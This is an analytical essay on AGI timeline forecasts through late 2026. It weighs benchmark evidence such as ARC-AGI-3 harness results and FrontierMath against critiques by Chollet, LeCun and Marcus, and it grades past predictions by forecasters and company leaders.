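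Products rely on notes instead. Coding agents save files for later use and replace old parts of a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Patel found that one of them, Claude Code, would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. These losses compound over six months of full-time work, which is about 1,000 hours, or 2,000 summaries at one every half hour. If each summary keeps 99.9% of what matters, 14% is left at the end, compared with 82% if each keeps 99.99%. Permanent files avoid the repeated summarising, but the model still has to record the right things and look them up when they are needed.

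Patel also made an easier forecast, giving even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. This looks plausible. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a score of only 41.4% on a test of business workflows that run across several applications. An AI could do the taxes well without getting better at them the next year, so success would be weak evidence for the 2032 forecast.

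### Learning unfamiliar tasks

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A model trained on enough examples of one skill may be excellent at it but bad at learning any other. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he thinks the pursuit of ever larger models blurred the distinction between having a skill and being able to learn new ones. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Even so, he told Patel in August 2025 that he expected AGI in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of ten.

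The tasks in ARC-AGI-2 are puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each task, out of between two and ten who tried it. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, the leading models scored below 5%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

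ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan how to win. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.50% at release, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two leading models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, less than six months after the release.

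Success on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did not predict success on the newer ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. It was clear in July that the high score was not proof that AI could learn unfamiliar things. By September, it was also clear that the low score was not proof of a deep obstacle.

OpenAI advertised a different figure for Astra, 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that both scores are genuine but come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its private reasoning disappears after each action. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning from one action to the next and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark,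 ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning effort setting made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but a large difference under the standard harness, presumably because the model had to work out again things it had already understood. At least for Astra, much of the apparent failure to learn was therefore due to forgetting.

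Memory alone doesn't explain the rise, though. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which still left it far below Astra's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a roughly eightfold increase in two months.

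OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6%, but the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers took such changes as a sign that the company was rerunning tests to get the best result. The simpler explanation here is that OpenAI seems to have switched effort settings, since ARC Prize's table lists both scores, one for maximum effort and one for high effort. The switch was selective, but a 1.3-point difference hardly matters when scores are this high.

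Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

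This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. It isn't conclusive on Chollet's definition, because the test counts only experience from the start of the game. Astra had already learned from far more text than anyone could read, and ARC-AGI-3 has public games that developers can study and imitate. By mid-November, ARC Prize also listed models from Google and Anthropic above 97%. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was at 6%, though it scores 78% on ARC-AGI-2. The list doesn't separate scores by harness, and the highest ones probably come from the Provider Adapter. The quick gains by Google and Anthropic could reflect a general improvement in leading models, or a few companies training hard on puzzle games.

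Some evidence from outside the benchmark supports the first explanation. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate the lights and knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This is a single anecdote about programming, where models are strongest.

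Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people might look back and decide AGI was created around now. ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games are a narrow sample of those skills. They follow fixed rules, always respond in the same way to the same action, and have a definite end. ARC Prize had said before any model did well that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Live Science reports that Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and fell in the firm's ranking for realistic office tasks. A general ability to learn new things should have improved those results too.

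Chollet can fairly say that these results didn't come from pre-training alone, which is what he had criticised. Developers added reinforcement learning, long reasoning and better memory. But they raised the score from 0.50% to 62.7% in half a year with methods already in use, so if this was the capability keeping AI from human level, the delay was short.

### Models of the physical world

LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in late 2025 to found a company. He thinks a system that learns by predicting the next word will never understand the world well enough to plan in it. One of his arguments is arithmetical. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, independently of the others. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

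(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

The formula is correct, but e need not be 0.1%, and models can recover from most errors. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, notice their mistakes, and do better when they write more. An agent that wrote a million tokens per task and succeeded half the time would make an unrecoverable error about once every 1.4 million tokens. METR's results suggest that e has fallen steadily with training, so the argument doesn't set a fixed limit on what language models can do.

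LeCun's other argument is that text leaves out much of what children learn by seeing. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the optic nerves, at roughly two megabytes a second. That is similar to the volume of text used to train a large language model. From this visual data the child learns things people seldom write down, such as that objects fall when dropped and that a cup has a far side. Present models train on images and video too, but LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

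His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder that turns each image or stretch of video x into a short description E(x), and a predictor P that guesses the next description from the present one and an action a. Training reduces the error

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where y is what actually happens next. Since the error concerns descriptions and not pixels, the encoder can ignore the leaves. (An encoder that gave everything the same description would have no error at all, so designers have to add something that rules this out.) To plan, the system imagines many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and chooses the one that ends closest to its goal.

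JEPA works on a small scale. At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained *V-JEPA 2* on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled robot arms in laboratories it had never seen. When given pictures of the intermediate steps, it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up and move an object. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, has only about 15 million weights and trains on one chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained models and does comparably well on simple control tasks. These results show that JEPA is a promising way to control robots, but not that language models can't learn to do the same or that JEPA could do tasks such as writing a legal brief.

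Language models have also begun to control robots. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a test that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. Nine language models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial jobs, while separate software kept it balanced. All nine got full marks for navigating a warehouse. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts and scored 71 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, the version OpenAI had released in September, scored 46.

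The models did worse at handling objects. None of them got a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever they put a box on a shelf, they did it by squeezing the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. The models had five practice runs at each job and could save written instructions for themselves, which made the test close to Patel's saxophone lesson. The instructions didn't help with laundry.

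Some of the difficulty may come from the robot's controls. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten after Robocurve let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, with no change to the model.

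Specialised systems are further along. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Google builds its robotics models by training its Gemini language models further on robot movements, so this is a success for the approach LeCun rejects. However, sorting known parts on a production line is much easier than tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

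Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the broader version of LeCun's claim. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game in its own compact notation, recording where things were and how they affected one another, and used this to plan sequences of moves. Astra therefore built a model of a world, though only a grid, and planned with it. LeCun's remaining objection concerns touch, weight and continuous movement.

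How much this delays human-level AI depends on the definition. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, so an AI could meet it without physical skills. High-level machine intelligence includes every task, so it also requires skills such as loading a dishwasher. In October 2024, LeCun said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and warned that it could take much longer because things in AI almost always do.

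### Reasoning beyond the training data

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the same basic objection to neural networks since the 1990s. In one early demonstration, he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it copied the other digits and put a 0 at the end. A person would infer the rule "repeat whatever you see", but the network had learned the patterns in its examples, where the last digit was always 0.

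He thinks large language models have the same weakness on a larger scale. They do well on problems close to their training data and fail unpredictably on those further away, but the data now covers so much that the weakness is hard to notice. He proposes combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those in a conventional program. He hasn't predicted a specific year for AGI, but in December 2024 he bet that no AI would manage at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

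Researchers at Apple supplied some of his favourite evidence. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, for example that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 65%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well with few discs, but their accuracy collapsed as discs were added, even when the researchers told them the procedure.

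The kiwi result is more persuasive than the Tower of Hanoi result. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for 15. Critics replied that a model can run out of room to write that many moves, and that it can easily write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Few people could list a thousand moves without a slip either. But a programmable calculator doesn't make such slips, and Marcus argues that a machine that has understood a rule should be able to apply it every time.

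Later results in mathematics count against his view. Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched the hardest section, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a corrected version. Epoch puts the score at 97.6% and considers the section saturated.

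OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has seen many of the problems, but Epoch withholds some as a check. Astra's score on the whole set is so high that it must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too, unless the corrections removed them. FrontierMath can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, because the program checks only the answer.

An open problem is a better test, since no solution can be in the training data. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s. It concerns networks of points and lines in which removing any single line never disconnects points that were connected. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops that together pass along each line exactly twice. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that model also helped solve long-standing problems.

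These are OpenAI's own claims about products it sells, so they deserve less weight than Epoch's score unless outside mathematicians or formal proof-checking software confirms the results. Even one confirmed proof would refute the strong claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. Marcus could still defend the weaker claim about reliability, because a model that produces one good proof in a hundred attempts is useful to a mathematician who checks them all, but an accountant needs nearly every answer to be right.

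Reliability has improved less than peak performance. Live Science reports that OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's hallucination rate (how often it confidently states falsehoods) at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, using a different test, found a fall from 92% to 51%. On that test, the model is still very poor at recognising what it doesn't know. Mollick thinks the remaining gaps in the newest models are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual tasks done with a computer.

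Some of the progress has also come from neural networks using explicit rules, much as Marcus recommended. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a path-finder for a maze game, then added separate programs for combat and for predicting the movements of guards, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize's page for its October research summit describes the leading systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic".

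### Whether a workaround refutes the claim

Sorting the evidence by how each ability arrived gives a mixed result:

| Claimed gap | Supplied by scale and training | Worked around with added components | Still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Using corrections within a session | Saved notes, compaction | Getting better at a job over months |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | Most of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning kept between actions | The same ability shown in open-ended settings |
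| Models of the physical world | Symbolic models of simple games | Balance software, better robot controls | Dependable grasping by general-purpose models |
| Reasoning beyond the training data | Very hard mathematics | Writing and running programs | Knowing when an answer is unreliable |

The boundary between the first two columns is blurry, because a model has to be trained to take good notes or write useful programs. The same notebook would have helped GPT-2 very little.

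Whether the middle column counts against the critics depends on what they claimed. Like the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a good enough notebook could let a model automate office work sooner than a critic predicted. That would refute the critic's date, but not the claim that frozen weights can't absorb experience. Marcus may turn out to be right that pure neural networks were never going to be enough, but wrong about how long it would take to add what was missing, because letting a model run programs required no great discovery.

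A workaround deserves less credit when a person has to build a new one for every task. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness handmade for one ARC-AGI-3 game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's designers had done the learning for the model. Astra solved nearly all the games with the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about any of them. By this standard, the Provider Adapter closes the gap that the handmade harness leaves open, at least for short games.

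ARC Prize keeps the standard harness for its headline comparison because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. It also wants to compare companies on equal terms, as it told The Decoder when OpenAI published its July results. Both are good reasons for a benchmark, but the higher score is more relevant for forecasting jobs.

Models have also started to build their own workarounds. Astra wrote its maze programs without being told how, and Robocurve made its new robot controls with OpenAI's coding agent. If this becomes routine, closing a gap that once took a team of engineers for each new task might take only a few hours of computing.

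Memory is the hardest case to settle, because notes that help an AI for an afternoon may fail over six months, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 are short. Employers could test this by giving an AI the same job for six months, letting it keep any notes, and comparing its work in the last month with its work in the first. If it improves about as much as a new employee would, learning on the job no longer counts as a missing capability, whether or not the AI's weights change. If it doesn't, Patel's December 2025 estimate that human-level learning on the job will arrive between 2030 and 2035 still stands.

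## How earlier forecasts of both kinds have fared

Nobody can check Patel's estimate before 2030, but by late 2026 enough predictions with shorter deadlines could be checked to show a pattern. People who predicted benchmark scores mostly underestimated progress, while company leaders who predicted what AI would do in the world mostly overestimated it.

### Benchmark scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity and answered shorter-term questions about AI and other technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the results AI achieved on three tests of language models (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), while experts had given 21%, 25% and 44%. Both groups did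 worse on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The participants expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to get much cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. This only modestly supports extrapolating AI progress, since many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

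People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades forecasts of five benchmark scores at the end of 2025, made by 421 people recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Few of those who explained their forecasts had extrapolated the trend in Cybench scores, and many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous.

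Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later scored his own and other people's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less. The table combines his figures with those from the panel and the 2025 survey.

| Forecasters | Question | Due | Median forecast | Observed |
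|---|---|---|---|---|
| 421 survey respondents | RE-Bench (human baseline = 1) | End of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath | End of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 survey respondents | SWE-bench Verified | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| 421 survey respondents | OSWorld (computer use) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| 421 survey respondents | Cybench | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 421 survey respondents | Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | End of 2025 | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
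| LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | End of 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| LEAP experts | Time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| LEAP public | Time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
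| LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion a year | $105 billion by August 2026 |

The panel's reports support Todd's conclusion but make two of the misses look less dramatic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, so the result may depend on which problems are used. According to a note under the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had together already solved three of those five. The forecast was still much too low, but GPT-5.2's lead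 over earlier models was smaller than the percentages imply.

Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach a time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates the result to 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast but fell slightly short of the other two groups' medians. All three groups still badly underestimated the pace. From a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April, they expected the time horizon to roughly double by December, but it doubled before the survey closed. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year.

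The worst miss was on FrontierMath. Todd, more optimistic than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He attributes the miss partly to misreading percentages. If ability grows steadily, the odds of solving a problem, p/(1 − p), where p is the score, tend to grow by a constant factor. A rise from 2% to 4% therefore represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

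The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the 2025 survey opened and 40.7% at the end of that year, so the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 34. The same increase over a second year would bring the score to 96%, close to what happened. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open. Starting from 24%, the same calculation predicts only 60% for the end of 2026. Both predictions are well above Todd's, but the gap between them shows how much an extrapolation can depend on one early data point. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable.

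Some forecasters overestimated progress on the same benchmark. In early 2025, the 15 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of 65.7%, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 52% to 78.5%. The result was 40.7%, below that range. Fifteen people are a small sample, but their forecasts show that optimism about benchmarks has not been reliable every year.

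### Revenue and jobs

Forecasters underestimated revenue even when they were right about benchmarks. The 421 respondents expected the three companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, about half the actual figure. This may be partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many of them also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI calculates that even threefold growth from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

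Revenue grew faster still in 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A straight-line forecast would have done well. When a reader asked, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, what the two companies would earn by the end of 2026, the reply gave trend-based figures of $100 billion for Anthropic and $60 billion for OpenAI, but added that it was hard to imagine Anthropic overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by August. Todd erred the other way, predicting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which would require revenue to about double again in the last four months.

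Predictions about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he agrees that there hasn't been one. The 421 respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but 0.6% did. LEAP panellists mostly expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, roughly the same as a year earlier. The actual share was 5.7%, so their forecast was too low, as usual, but only by about 1.7 percentage points.

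### *AI 2027* against its own timetable

The *AI 2027* team graded its scenario in February 2026 and, according to Observer (2026), thought progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% from the August update by Lifland and colleagues.

If the pace stays constant, these percentages convert into dates. The scenario has AI passing the human level in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 41 months and happen around September 2028. At 70–90%, it would happen between autumn 2027 and summer 2028. A scenario that looked extreme to many readers in 2025 was off by about a third on the early part of its timetable. But the early part is the easiest to predict, and results from 2025 can't show whether the speed-up in AI research forecast for 2027 will happen.

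A single figure for pace also obscures how much the results varied. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that point. According to Naam's figures, however, the scenario was far too optimistic about the length of real tasks. The team also chose which predictions to compare and how to weigh them, so others could reasonably arrive at a different percentage.

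### The mathematics forecast for 2054

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers also estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their median date was about 2054. The survey's examples were the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that one of its models had solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. In October the company claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Todd treats the forecast as badly wrong, though he says AI only "seems" to have solved the prize problem and checking the proof could take several years. If the proof holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Otherwise, the forecast could still turn out to be wrong by decades, but it is too early to know.

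The researchers' median of 2054 allows some chance of an earlier date, so an early success wouldn't by itself prove them unreasonable. If the yearly chance of success were constant, that median would imply a probability of about 4% by September 2026. Other forecasters gave similarly low odds. Todd put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts on an easier question, which also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI, and they gave a 60% chance by 2040.

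Even in the summer of 2026 the speed of progress was hard to see. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points in a plane. Wiblin (2026) recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* on 3 July, two months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. He reported that mathematicians were impressed by the May result, but he was slightly surprised that AI hadn't accomplished more in mathematics. He expected AI to become superhuman in the subject and didn't consider the May result much evidence about AGI.

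### Claims by company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by 4 September, four were too optimistic and one was correct. The correct prediction, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The ledger graded this forecast by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Headcount is an imperfect test of his claim that AI would read scans better, but the increase shows that his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong.

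Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was also wrong. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by the same deadline, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce by then. The ledger lists both forecasts as misses, but they were closer than Hinton's or Musk's. Wiblin cites Anthropic's statement that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code in 2026, so Amodei's figure was at least half a year late even at his own company. According to Wiblin, agents were too unreliable for most uses in October 2025, but by December tens of thousands of programmers were delegating substantial projects to them.

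Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have corrected for this by assuming that anything promised in six months would take six to 18 months. That rule fits the claims about code and agents but not Musk's, which most people would say is still unfulfilled. The ledger's 20% success rate is no better as a general guide, because the ledger covers five claims picked for their prominence and uses two language models to check its evidence.

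Other leaders have pushed back their predicted dates as time passed. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that Amodei predicted something much like AGI within two to three years in a 2023 interview, and was still saying two to three years about 20 months later. Observer reports that in January 2026 he also predicted AI would do most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. He will probably miss that January 2027 deadline, because OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of their research tasks of two to four hours.

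### Dates that keep their distance

Some older evidence supports the idea that AGI is always the same number of years away. For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions made since 1950. Over a third of those with a usable date put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. One explanation is that people choose a date near enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold them to it.

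The dataset had only 95 dated predictions covering six decades. Most came from people who had chosen to publish a prediction, and their definitions differed. Still, anyone who predicted in the 1970s that AI would match humans in 20 years was wrong. That is a reason for caution about some current forecasts, such as LEAP's from spring 2026, when the median was 24 years away among experts and 21 among superforecasters.

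The AI Impacts surveys don't fit the pattern, because their date for high-level machine intelligence has moved closer. It was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 18 in December 2024. The shift is more impressive because, under Laplace's rule, each year without AGI would have moved the date later. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and they consider this agreement a stronger signal than any single method gives. They also warn that all the methods have serious limitations. Forecasters who agree may also share the same mistakes, since they may be relying on the same news.

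Repeated revisions in the same direction also suggest that forecasters updated too slowly. Someone who expects to move a forecast to an earlier date next year should already have moved it. By that standard, the survey forecasts changed too slowly, although different people answered each survey.

Individual forecasters have been less consistent. Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that AGI before 2029 now seemed "substantially less likely", because he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by then and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, so the faster progress he had thought possible did happen, but late. He had also noted that the year's growth might be a single jump from o3, followed by a return to the slower average, which was consistent with the data available that August.

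In 2025 the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, partly because of corrections to its model, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Wiblin says he made a video about why so many experts had become more cautious and published it just as they changed their minds again. Karpathy called coding agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Karpathy had changed his mind about agents, but Wiblin doesn't report that he changed his ten-year estimate for AGI.

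Wiblin moved his dates earlier by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. Christiano, who lost the Olympiad bet, wrote in March 2026 that the pace of AI was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2019 and 2021. He thought a date one to four years away was consistent with current trends.

The LEAP panel hardly changed its forecast of AI's effect on society. Its members rate how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level seven and electricity is level eight. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters changed their answer by no more than one level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. After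 such large errors on benchmarks, this could be a failure to learn from them, or it could be admirable restraint if panellists doubted all along that benchmark scores would translate into effects on society.

### Did the cautious say anything testable?

Some forecasters did badly when they predicted scores or particular feats. The clearest example is the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold. According to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people in July 2025 who predicted the coming progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but he may have to withdraw that if the proofs survive checking.

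Forecasts based on a missing capability have a more mixed record. In 2025, several critics argued that AI agents would not do significant jobs without continual learning or a much more reliable architecture. Wiblin saw no progress on either, yet agents became useful within months, apparently through more scaling and reinforcement learning. That counts against anyone who expected agents to remain useless without these capabilities. But most of the critics were talking about whether agents could do jobs, which is different from completing well-specified projects.

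Wiblin's best evidence for them comes from two small businesses that Andon Labs had AI agents manage. The agent running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and handled the Swedish paperwork, but it also ordered 120 eggs with no means of cooking them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The balance of a shop in San Francisco fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, so these results are hard to judge. Wiblin would take a profitable shop as a sign that AI was close to doing whole jobs.

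Many cautious forecasts can't be assessed yet because their deadlines haven't passed. Marcus's bet on ten demanding tasks runs until the end of 2027. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a dated prediction, which most sceptics don't. It also describes progress up to o3-mini, an early-2025 model, as slow and incremental, but benchmark results since then don't support that description. The prediction for 2030 could still be right, depending on what the benchmarks measure.

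### High scores and human-level ability

Epoch AI points out that Erdil differs from Lifland partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to AGI. High scores therefore give him little reason to change his date. Among the 421 respondents, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but they were not more accurate. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

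Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that have resolved had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is, so far, limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust.

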